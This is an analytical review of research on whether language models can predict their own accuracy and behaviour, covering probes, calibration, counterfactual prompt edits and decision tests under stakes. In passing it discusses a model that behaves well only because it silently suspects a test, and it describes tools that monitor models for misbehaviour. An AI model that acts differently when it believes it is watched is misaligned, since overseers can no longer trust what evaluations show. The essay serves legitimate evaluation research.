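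The researchers used probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input while it processes a question. One probe predicted model A's success from A's own activations, and another predicted it from model B's. Over all the questions, the probe on A's activations had no consistent advantage. The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe on A's activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set, but in mathematics it had no advantage.

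The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think it reflects whether the model retrieves a fact from memory, which differs between models. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself.

The effect is small. In a follow-up that added a larger model, the AUROC from Gemma-2-9B's own activations was 0.034 higher than that from the best outside model's on one set of trivia questions. The published figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, so even Gemma's own activations were barely better than guessing on these questions.

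Scoring only disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. During training, signs that B would succeed were usually signs that A would too, so the probe learned to rely on them. On the selected questions, A fails whenever B succeeds, so those signs are misleading. The gap is still evidence that the activations contain something particular to each model, but part of it comes from B's signs misleading the outside probe rather than from A's signs helping.

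Even when a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, the advantage needn't come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. The advantage is also unreliable, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found none when models predicted the effects of edits to a prompt.

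### What models learn from their own record

A model that gets better at predicting its own accuracy may have learned to monitor itself, or it may have learned which kinds of question it gets wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Accuracy here means the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

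On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Part of this improvement may come from the change in measurement, because the untrained models stated a percentage, while a probe read the trained models' confidence from their activations.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the models' consistency, which is

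1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if it finds every option equally likely. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 1%.

After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though its accuracy was lower on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer. After training on arithmetic, its confidence on a new kind of arithmetic problem correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence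 again followed consistency. In general, confidence followed accuracy on questions that resembled the training questions and consistency on the rest.

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model seems to detect how stable its own answer is. They call learning its accuracy on familiar kinds of question "third-person", because an observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. To check whether the probe was simply picking up the answer probabilities at the end of the network, they retrained the models with the probe attached halfway through it. Confidence still followed consistency, but the closer match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

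The "first-person" label needs one more test, because the study had no second model. Different models may be unsure about the same questions, and a second model trained on A's record might also make predictions that follow A's consistency. Even if the label is right, confidence based on consistency, like agreement between samples, misses errors that a model makes repeatedly.

### Do these findings conflict?

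Ackerman reports evidence of self-knowledge in most recent models, while Moran and Whiting report no significant evidence of it in any area they tested. Both findings could be true of the same models, because Ackerman tests whether a model's decisions follow its own past results, and Moran and Whiting test whether a model's confidence shows where it will do better than another model.

Suppose every model can tell how rarely a fact appears online but knows nothing else about its own chances of answering correctly. Rarity isn't on Ackerman's list of cues, and question length and topic capture little of it. Each model would pass on questions about rare facts, which it mostly got wrong, so his partial correlation would be positive, but pairwise calibration between equally good models would be zero. Asking how many college-educated people would know the answer partly accounts for rarity, but questions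 that are hard for people aren't always hard for a language model.

Moran and Whiting's design could easily miss a private signal with an effect as small as the one in Ashuach and colleagues' probes. They recorded only a yes or no for each question, which discards degrees of confidence. They also asked for confidence directly, and when Ackerman did that, the answers mostly followed surface cues more closely, and the model's token uncertainty less closely, than delegation decisions did. Also, if equally accurate models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, few questions remain on which a model's knowledge of itself could show.

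Ackerman's baseline tests would allow a more direct comparison, because his models answered the same sets of questions. For questions on which two models had different results, he could check whether each model's delegation decisions follow its own results or the other's. If they follow its own results, the models can act on private information, which neither the probes nor pairwise calibration has shown.

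On present evidence, outsiders can also learn most of what a model's confidence reveals about its chances of being right. This makes confidence less useful for choosing between equally good models. For a user with only one model, a warning that a question is hard for every model is just as useful as one specific to that model, and another source can provide it. When Xiao and colleagues allowed an error rate of 5%, Llama3-70B could answer 30% more of the questions using confidence estimates from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on eight records than using its own untrained confidence.

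## Testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour under changed inputs

Counterfactual questions about an agent's own behaviour are much easier to settle than those about elections, because a developer can go back to any point in a conversation, change one thing and collect as many new replies as the budget allows. For example, a developer can test whether an agent that refused a refund would have granted it if the customer had written more politely.

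A single rerun proves little because an agent's response to the same request can vary. It might refuse the original request 90% of the time and a politer version 60% of the time. The examiner therefore samples both versions repeatedly, compares the refusal rates, and asks the agent whether the edit would change the rate by more than a stated amount.

### Predicting features of a reply

An older kind of test keeps the prompt unchanged and asks the model what its reply will be like. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) includes three such tasks. In the first, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it said which of several words were on its list, and the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. In the second, models predicted whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Gemini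 2.5 Pro scored 32%. In the third, models ranked exam questions by how hard they would find them. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small models about 60%. Reasoning models did no better than similar models without reasoning.

Ezra and colleagues compare all these figures with a 50% baseline for guessing, which isn't always the right one. Most of the words offered in the first task were not on the models' lists, so a model that always said no would have beaten 50%. On the second task, nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. They may have been describing the rules they thought they followed.

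A newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, does better on a similar test in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). It saw only a user's message and answered four-option multiple-choice questions about the reply it would give, such as its opening words, its format and how firmly it would commit to a view. It got 58% of 489 questions right, and 63% after training on questions about its own behaviour. Guessing would give 25%. A more capable model, GLM-5.3, got 48% without any information about Qwen, so much of Qwen's behaviour can be predicted from how chatbots generally behave. A program trained to make this kind of prediction from Qwen's activations got 71%, so the activations contained information that Qwen's own predictions did not reflect.

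### Planted hints

Most tests that change the prompt use a planted hint. The examiner adds a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to an exam question, and the model answers B. The examiner then asks the model whether its answer would change without the hint, removes the hint and samples new answers. If the model still answers B without the hint, the correct reply was no.

Planted hints make the test easy to run because the examiner knows in advance which part of the prompt to ask about. But a model can learn to look for hints without learning anything about the other causes of its behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models to write reasoning that would let a second model predict their answers to a changed prompt. The gain was 35 points with planted hints but 2 points with more general changes,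 such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture.

These figures concern the usefulness of a model's written reasoning to a reader, so they are only indirect evidence about self-prediction. They are also on different scales. The 2 points are accuracy, while the 35 points are a gain in

√(share of hint-driven answers caught × share of other answers cleared).

This measure is very low when a model rarely reports using a hint, so it has a lot of room to rise. Suppose the reader catches 20% of hint-driven answers before training and 65% afterwards, and clears 95% of the others both times. The measure rises by 35 points, from 44% to 79%. If hints drove a third of the answers, accuracy would rise by only 15 points. That is still far more than 2 points, so the warning about hints still applies. The training did not even carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against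 one.

### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and then searches for its cause. The method, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and sample 30 replies to each.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the replies. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
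3. Have the investigator try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new replies after each. Another model applies the fixed question to every reply.
4. Have a judge check how well the results support the investigator's explanation.

Each edit then becomes a claim for a model to assess, which states that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Edits with effects in between are left out. Given 30 replies with the edit and 30 without, there is less than a one in a thousand chance that an edit with no effect would appear to change the rate by at least 50 points.

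In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after one of the investigator's edits, which renamed the parameters a and b.

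| Edit | Replies with the error | Change | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | 80 points | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | 43 points | Left out |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% | 30 points | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

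Gemma seems to have mistaken max for the highest possible result because of the names. The false claims are good test questions because they looked promising enough for the investigator to try. Many readers would expect an explanatory comment to fix the error.

### Untrained and trained models

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on claims about themselves, using about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so the larger model's improvement can't come from copying a stronger investigator. To save money, they used 10 replies per prompt instead of 30 in the training data, which made the labels noisier.

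The researchers kept the planted-hint tests for evaluation and took no training examples from them. In one test, a user asks whether someone behaved badly and adds an opinion. The other adds hints to exam questions. In each, half the hints had changed the model's answer and half had made no difference, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of "yes" replies. Opus 4.8 served as an outside observer, reading the same transcripts.

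| Model and type of hint | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen3.5-397B never predicted this for users' opinions before training. After training it still rarely did, identifying 11% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, with no false alarms. Its AUROC is better than its accuracy suggests, so an examiner who read its token probabilities and set a lower threshold for "yes" would identify more of these cases.

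On the exam questions, a predictor can also do well without knowing much about the model. The model's answer tended to be correct when the hint made no difference, so a correct answer is a decent clue that the hint didn't matter. Opus can use this clue better than Qwen3-8B can.

Training also improved both models on new CHIVE claims. Some came from the same mixture of conversations as the training data, and others from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models in invented scenarios to look for misbehaviour. On every set, the trained models' AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus's. This is good progress for an 8-billion-parameter model, but an outside observer with only the transcript could do as well.

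Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than identifying what caused a behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the large model improved from 59% to 68% at reporting when a hint had influenced it, but the small one didn't improve. The trained models' explanations of ordinary behaviour helped weak outside models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

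Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, reversed the task by asking models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The edits usually worked but changed far more of the input than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models typically changed too little to alter their answer.

### Correct predictions without introspection

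Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the trained models had privileged access to the causes of their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about Qwen, and then trained both on an equal number about Llama. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, the model predicting itself did no better than the other one. Tools that read activations gave no advantage either. Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 when it predicted Gemma's behaviour from the transcript alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 with the help of one of three such tools.

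An earlier test by Li and colleagues, which used the same pair of models but only planted hints, did find an advantage for self-prediction. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that a model may have to learn its general habits before any private signal can help, and that this takes more data when the behaviour is so varied.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also reports an advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate observer role. In tests on five kinds of misbehaviour, its average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger outside models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647, but an outside model without that training scored 0.828. The two trained outside models may therefore have been poor monitors, so their low scores are weak evidence that Qwen used private information.

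The observer's gains over other methods were largest on the two tests with changed inputs. One test is to predict whether Qwen would have judged a dispute differently if the user hadn't given an opinion. In the other, Qwen estimates quantities such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes, sometimes with a note that a high estimate will send money to a bad cause. The note tends to lower Qwen's estimates. Predicting the effect of adding such a note was easier than predicting the effect of removing one. The researchers' explanation is that models more readily predict bias in a future answer than report it in a past one.

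Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Suppose a model used to follow a hint and now ignores it. The description "my answer would change without the hint" used to be accurate but is now false. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models only on descriptions of their old behaviour and found that the models' explanations fitted their new behaviour better than their old behaviour. Memorising the training examples can't explain this result. But if a model has access to its latest answer and that answer contradicts the hint, it can infer that the hint had no effect, as could any observer with the same information.

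### What the edits leave out

CHIVE's main results exclude a lot of behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording, for no reason that anyone could state. Karvonen and colleagues used language models to remove claims with vague causes, edits whose effects another agent couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This filtering, together with balancing the true and false claims, cut Gemma's set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

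The filters don't seem to have given the trained models an advantage. With all the claims restored, the small model's AUROC was 0.015 higher than Opus's, and the large model's was 0.033 higher. Their lead was largest on claims with vague causes, where knowing a model's habits may help more than reading the prompt closely.

Even the unfiltered set lacks rare behaviour and edits with moderate effects. An examiner could include moderate effects by asking for the new rate instead of a yes or no. The researchers asked for rates on CHIVE-style edits in a second stage of training for the Qwen observer, and used the Brier rule to score each forecast against the measured rate. If Gemma had forecast a 40% error rate for the names upper and lower, where the true rate was about 57%, its score would have been only about 0.03 worse than that of a perfect forecast.

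The even split between true and false claims also differs from normal use, where most edits to a prompt have no important effect. When tested on users' opinions, the trained Qwen3-8B replied "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. If opinions changed only 5% of its answers, about two-thirds of its "yes" replies would be wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the behaviour CHIVE finds is fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt instead of asking for a prediction, so the test is mainly useful as practice for cases where nobody can run it. In a comment published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm because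 it suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. To check this by editing the prompt, an examiner would need to write a prompt realistic enough to convince the model that the harm was real.

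## Testing whether an agent acts well on what it believes

An agent can judge its chances of success accurately and still take on work it should refuse. To detect this, an examiner has to know which choice the agent's estimate supports, and that depends on what success and failure are worth.

Suppose success earns r, failure costs c, and declining the task earns nothing. An agent that gives itself a probability p of success expects to earn pr − (1 − p)c by accepting. This is positive when

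p > c/(r + c).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 50% if success earns $1 and failure costs $1, and 83% if failure costs $5.

### Bad beliefs and bad choices

An agent can lose money because its probabilities are wrong or because it doesn't follow them. To separate these losses, the examiner compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by applying the threshold to its own probabilities, and then to the true ones:

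loss from bad beliefs = earnings on true probabilities − earnings on own probabilities

loss from bad choices = earnings on own probabilities − actual earnings

Agent B from the 100-task example succeeds on 40 of the 50 tasks it marks 90% and on 10 of the 50 it marks 30%. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, B accepts only the 50 tasks it marks 90% and scores 40 − 10 = 30. It would accept the same tasks with the correct probabilities of 80% and 20%, so its overconfidence does not lower its score.

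If each failure loses 5, the threshold rises to 83%. B still accepts the tasks it marks 90%, and earns 40 − 50 = −10. Had it given those tasks the correct probability of 80%, it would have declined everything and earned 0. B acted correctly on its own estimates, so the whole loss of 10 comes from their inaccuracy. Agent A, which says 50% every time, would also decline everything and earn 10 more than B.

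A more timid agent might have B's probabilities but decline every task at these stakes. It would also earn 0, making its loss from bad choices −10. But by its own estimate, each of the 50 confident tasks would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so it would be turning down an expected gain of 20. Its two mistakes would cancel out, and neither would show in its earnings alone. To test whether an agent acts sensibly, an examiner should therefore calculate its regret using the agent's own probabilities, because a bad choice always counts as a loss under them.

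### The Brier score as an average over stakes

B's overconfidence leads to a wrong choice only when the threshold lies between the chance B states and the true chance, which means between 80% and 90% or between 20% and 30%. An examiner often doesn't know what stakes an agent's users will face, but can average the losses over all possible thresholds. To keep the stakes comparable, we set r + c = 1, so the threshold t equals c and r equals 1 − t.

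Suppose an agent says p and follows its number. If the task would have succeeded, the agent wrongly declines it at every threshold above p and misses a gain of 1 − t each time. If the task fails, the agent wrongly accepts it at every threshold below p and loses t each time. The average losses are

∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2 for a success, and ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2 for a failure.

Each is half the Brier score of that forecast. So if every threshold is equally likely, an agent that follows its probabilities has an average loss, compared with perfect hindsight, of half its Brier score. B's score of 0.17 means an average loss of 0.085 per task. Only 0.005 of that comes from overconfidence, and the rest is from not knowing which tasks within each group would succeed. Log loss is the same average with each threshold t weighted by 1/(t(1 − t)), so thresholds near 0% and 100% count more.

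A user who knows the stakes of a decision should look at the agent's loss at the probability threshold those stakes imply, rather than at its Brier score. Using the Brier score to judge decisions also means assuming that the agent acts on its probabilities, and only testing its choices can show whether it does.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues ran such a test with the contracts mentioned earlier, which paid $1 for solving a short Python task and cost $1 for failing. Each model got nine contracts in a row, and its earlier decisions, submissions and results stayed in its context. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks across the nine contracts. For most of the models, the solvable tasks came from 271 that all of those models had solved, and the unsolvable ones came from 193 that all of them had failed.

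Half the contracts were solvable, so a model would break even by accepting all of them or none. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract on average. The average profit in dollars is half the difference between the acceptance rates for solvable and unsolvable contracts.

| Over the nine contracts | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | rose slightly | did not rise |
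| Average stated chance of success | barely changed | fell somewhat |
| Acceptance rate | barely changed | fell to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Profit | stayed near zero | rose |

Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. This can happen because a model that accepts every contract isn't using its ability to tell them apart. If such a model starts declining the half of the contracts it is least sure of, and so accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, its profit rises from zero to 15 cents per contract. Declining half at random would earn nothing.

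The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, again mainly by accepting fewer contracts. More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Discrimination got worse in several smaller models. All the models stayed overconfident, even after being shown their failures.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model's choices followed its stated probabilities. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had when it received the offer, then found the confidence threshold in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and lost money because the estimates were too high.

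The evidence for rational choice is weaker than this suggests. A model that accepts 95% of contracts regardless of its confidence would score at least 95% on this test, because a threshold of zero predicts 95% of its choices. The models also gave their confidence and decision in the same reply, so a model could have made the decision match the number it had just written.

The researchers also calculated how much each model appeared to value money, and found that more money was always worth more, as rational choice requires. But their formula guarantees this. A model at its threshold p_T is indifferent between accepting and declining, which means that

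value of the next dollar = (1 − p_T)/p_T × value of the last dollar.

Any threshold between 0% and 100% makes this positive. The calculation does show that the models' thresholds were generally above 50%, although the prompt told them to maximise profit. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion.

### When one mistake costs more

The contracts always had the same stakes, so they couldn't show whether a model changes its threshold when the stakes change. Servajean and Servajean tested this on the three two-choice tasks they had used to measure meta-d′. In some prompts, they warned the model that one answer carried a high risk. A model that heeds the warning should need stronger evidence before giving that answer.

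The table gives the thresholds for judging whether a passage was positive or negative, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves. A higher threshold means the model needs more evidence to give the second answer. The last column shows how many times worse a mistake would have to become to justify each shift. This number equals e^(d′ × shift), using the d′ from the earlier experiment.

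| | First answer risky | No warning | Second answer risky | Implied increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 18 and 9 times |
| Mistral Medium | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 2.3 and 2.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.3 and 1.4 times |

If GPT-5's d′ stayed at 3.24, the warning about the second answer cut its wrong uses of that answer from about 3% to 0.5%. But the warning also reduced how often GPT-5 gave the second answer when that answer was right, from 91% to 76%.

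Across the three tasks, GPT-5 shifted clearly in the right direction every time. The other two models usually did too, but five of their twelve shifts were either not statistically significant or possibly too small to matter. A model that switched answers at random to avoid the risky one would have become worse at the task, but sensitivity (d′) didn't clearly change in 23 of 27 comparisons. The models seem to have given up their least certain answers first, as acting on uncertainty requires.

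The warnings described the risk only in words, so there was no correct threshold to compare with. GPT-5's shift would be too large if a mistake were twice as bad as usual, and DeepSeek's would be too small if a mistake were ten times as bad. If the warnings stated in numbers how bad a mistake would be, an examiner could measure the regret.

### Failing to ask for help

Wang (2026) concludes more pessimistically in *MIRROR* that models have some knowledge of their weaknesses but don't act on it. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and called a subject weak for a model if the model's accuracy in it was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts from different subjects. They could attempt each part alone, use a tool or pass it on.

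The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of weak-subject parts that a model attempted alone and got wrong. Despite its name, it doesn't use stated confidence. The rate was 0.600 when the models had no information about their abilities and 0.605 when they saw their own scores. It was 0.514 when they were also told to act on the scores, and 0.143 when an outside program used the scores to decide which parts a model had to give up.

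We can learn little about the models from the fall to 0.143, because the program took weak-subject parts away from them and the measure counts only failures on those parts. Perfect enforcement would bring the measure to zero even if the scores were meaningless. It would be fairer to count failures in every subject. Wang's figures for 11 of the models are enough to do this, and to compare the result with giving up the same number of parts at random.

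| Condition | Parts given up | Failures on parts kept | Failures if given up at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 10% | 57% | |
| Model sees its scores | 15% | 54% | 54% |
| Scores and an instruction | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Outside program decides | 54% | 25% | 29% |

Failures are percentages of all parts, and the last column is calculated as if the extra parts given up were chosen at random from those the models kept when they had no information. Most of the program's benefit came from giving up more than half the work. Choosing which parts to give up by subject prevented only about four more failures per hundred parts than choosing at random.

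The rows where the models decide when to ask for help are more informative. With the scores and the instruction, the models asked more than twice as often, but they were hardly better than chance at choosing when to ask. This supports Wang's view that showing a model its scores isn't enough.

Of the parts that the program took away, the models would have got 38.7% right. Whether the whole system improves depends on how often the person or tool receiving the work gets it right. If they were always right, the success rate would rise from 43% to 75%. In a separate set of tasks, the recipients were right only half the time, and with that accuracy the success rate would rise from 37% to 47%.

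### Why the results seem to conflict

Barkan and colleagues judged each choice against the model's own estimate for that task, while Wang judged it against the model's record, which may not match what the model believed. Suppose a model thinks it has an 80% chance of solving a spatial puzzle when its real chance is 40%. If a success gains as much as a failure loses, attempting the puzzle is the right choice given the model's beliefs, so the model would pass Barkan and colleagues' test and fail Wang's. In terms of the two losses, the model's fault is a bad belief, but Wang attributes such failures to poor control.

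Showing models their scores was meant to correct their beliefs, but a model can accept that it is weak at spatial puzzles and still think a particular one looks easy. Wang could test for this by asking models, after showing them the scores, how likely they are to succeed on each part. If the probability stays high, the model hasn't applied the scores to the task. If it falls and the model goes ahead anyway, the model isn't acting on what it believes. Wang doesn't print the prompts for the four conditions, so it is also unclear whether the models knew the penalty for failing or asking for help.

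However, a difference in beliefs can't explain everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0 to 100, and let them abstain. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The models mostly kept answering even though a simple rule based on their stated confidence would have avoided large losses, so they failed to act on their stated beliefs. A model that always answers above 60% confidence, whatever the penalty, would lose heavily in this test even if it looked sensible in the $1 contracts.

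Servajean and Servajean's results fit this explanation. Two of their three models moved their thresholds in the right direction, but only as far as a two- or threefold increase in the stakes would justify. A model can therefore respond to risk, but much too weakly when the stakes are extreme.

More capable models may do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on three tasks, with 500 cases each: judging whether a patient has kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting which version of a survey experiment would produce the higher result. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision. The decision questions described the same threshold in different ways, such as acting above a 33% probability, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false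 alarm, or accepting a bet at 2:1 odds.

The researchers then tried to use a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief, to explain all of its answers about a case. For the most capable models, the belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well, even for a way of describing the stakes that the researchers had left out when fitting their statistical model. Weaker models were much less predictable. These results concern beliefs about the world, so a model that bets consistently on a kidney diagnosis may still misjudge when to ask for help with its own work.

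Some models form inaccurate beliefs and often fail to act on them. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) tested versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo on simple games with hidden information, such as a three-card form of poker. At each decision, it compared the model's stated belief about the hidden cards with the correct belief under ideal play, and the model's action with the best response to its stated belief. On average, the stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than those of a player who never updates. The actions were only slightly more consistent with the stated beliefs than chance, scoring 5% to 24% on a scale from chance (0%) to full consistency (100%). Some of this inconsistency may be an artefact, because the prompt for beliefs described an opponent who can't be exploited and the prompt for actions didn't describe the opponent.

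### Betting on the World Cup

Betting on real events adds another difficulty because the result of each bet also depends on luck. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI systems forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off. Each system searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could stake up to $100 of imaginary money. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds.

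| | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 55 | $1,471 | $118 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 103 | $8,660 | $322 | 3.7% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 104 | $6,305 | $650 | 10.3% |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | | | | |
| $100 on every favourite | | | 104 | $10,400 | $1,041 | 10.0% |

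The Brier scores here sum the squared errors on all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. The forecasts were nearly equal in quality. All four systems picked the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. The market had the best Brier score, but Claude and Grok had slightly better log losses than the market, and 104 matches are far too few to separate scores this close. Claude's and Grok's Brier scores differed by 0.0001, yet one lost $275 and the other won $650.

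Stake size accounts for some of the difference in profits. Gemini staked an average of $84 per bet and ChatGPT staked $27, so Gemini made more money despite a lower return per dollar. At ChatGPT's rate of return, Gemini's stakes would have earned about $690.

The choice of side mattered more. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money it staked on those, while Grok did so in only five of its 104 bets. The paper's summary describes betting against the market as unprofitable for all four systems. Grok's five bets are an exception, with a return of 33%, but they are too few to show skill.

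Backing an underdog can be a good decision if the payout is high enough. Suppose a $1 bet pays back $4 in total, for a gain of $3 or a loss of $1. Under the rule for accepting a task, an agent should take the bet if it puts the chance of winning above 25%. An agent that gives the underdog a 30% chance should therefore take it, even though it expects to lose 70% of the time. Claude won only a third of its bets, but that alone doesn't show that they were bad bets given its forecasts.

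The bookmakers' odds also included a margin of about 5%, so an agent that agreed with the market should have bet nothing. An agent should have backed a team with a market probability of 60% only if it believed the team's chance of winning was above about 63%. Grok bet on every match and Gemini on all but one, which was right only if each found an outcome the market had underpriced in nearly every match.

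The Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, bases the stake on how far the agent's probability exceeds the one implied by the odds. It stakes nothing on an 80% favourite when the odds also imply 80%. Ding and colleagues describe Grok's stakes as similar to the Kelly rule's because they rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85). But the stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with Grok's claimed advantage over the market, so by this measure its betting was less disciplined than its profit suggests.

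Luck could explain much of the rest. Favourites did unusually well in this tournament, and those with a market probability of around 62% won 78% of the time. Staking $100 on every favourite should have lost about $500 because of the bookmakers' margin, but it made $1,041, more than any of the AI systems made. If each system had staked the same amount on every bet, the standard error of its return would have been at least 8 percentage points for Grok and 14 for Claude. Even the 28-point gap between their returns is less than two standard errors of the difference.

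An examiner can remove most of this luck without waiting for more tournaments. The expected profit of a bet on the agent's own forecast is

stake × (probability × total payout per dollar − 1).

Comparing this with the best bet available given the same forecast gives the agent's regret before the match begins. Ding and colleagues have published the forecasts, stakes and odds needed to calculate it.

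### What else can look like a bad choice

All these tests compare a choice with a probability, and the comparison can fail if the examiner misunderstands either one. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success and declines a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. By its own estimate, it has given up an expected 60 cents. But it may dislike losses more than it likes gains, or have a goal the examiner left out, such as saving effort. Or its real estimate may be 45%, and 80% may be only what it says when asked.

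The risk aversion that Barkan and colleagues report has the same ambiguity. They told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and described past failures as signs of overconfidence, so a model that demanded 70% confidence may have been following instructions. Their formula also gives strange results as a description of how models value money. With a threshold of 70% at every level of wealth, each extra dollar would be worth 43% as much as the one before, and the fifth would be worth only 3% as much as the first. It is more plausible that the models partly distrust their own estimates.

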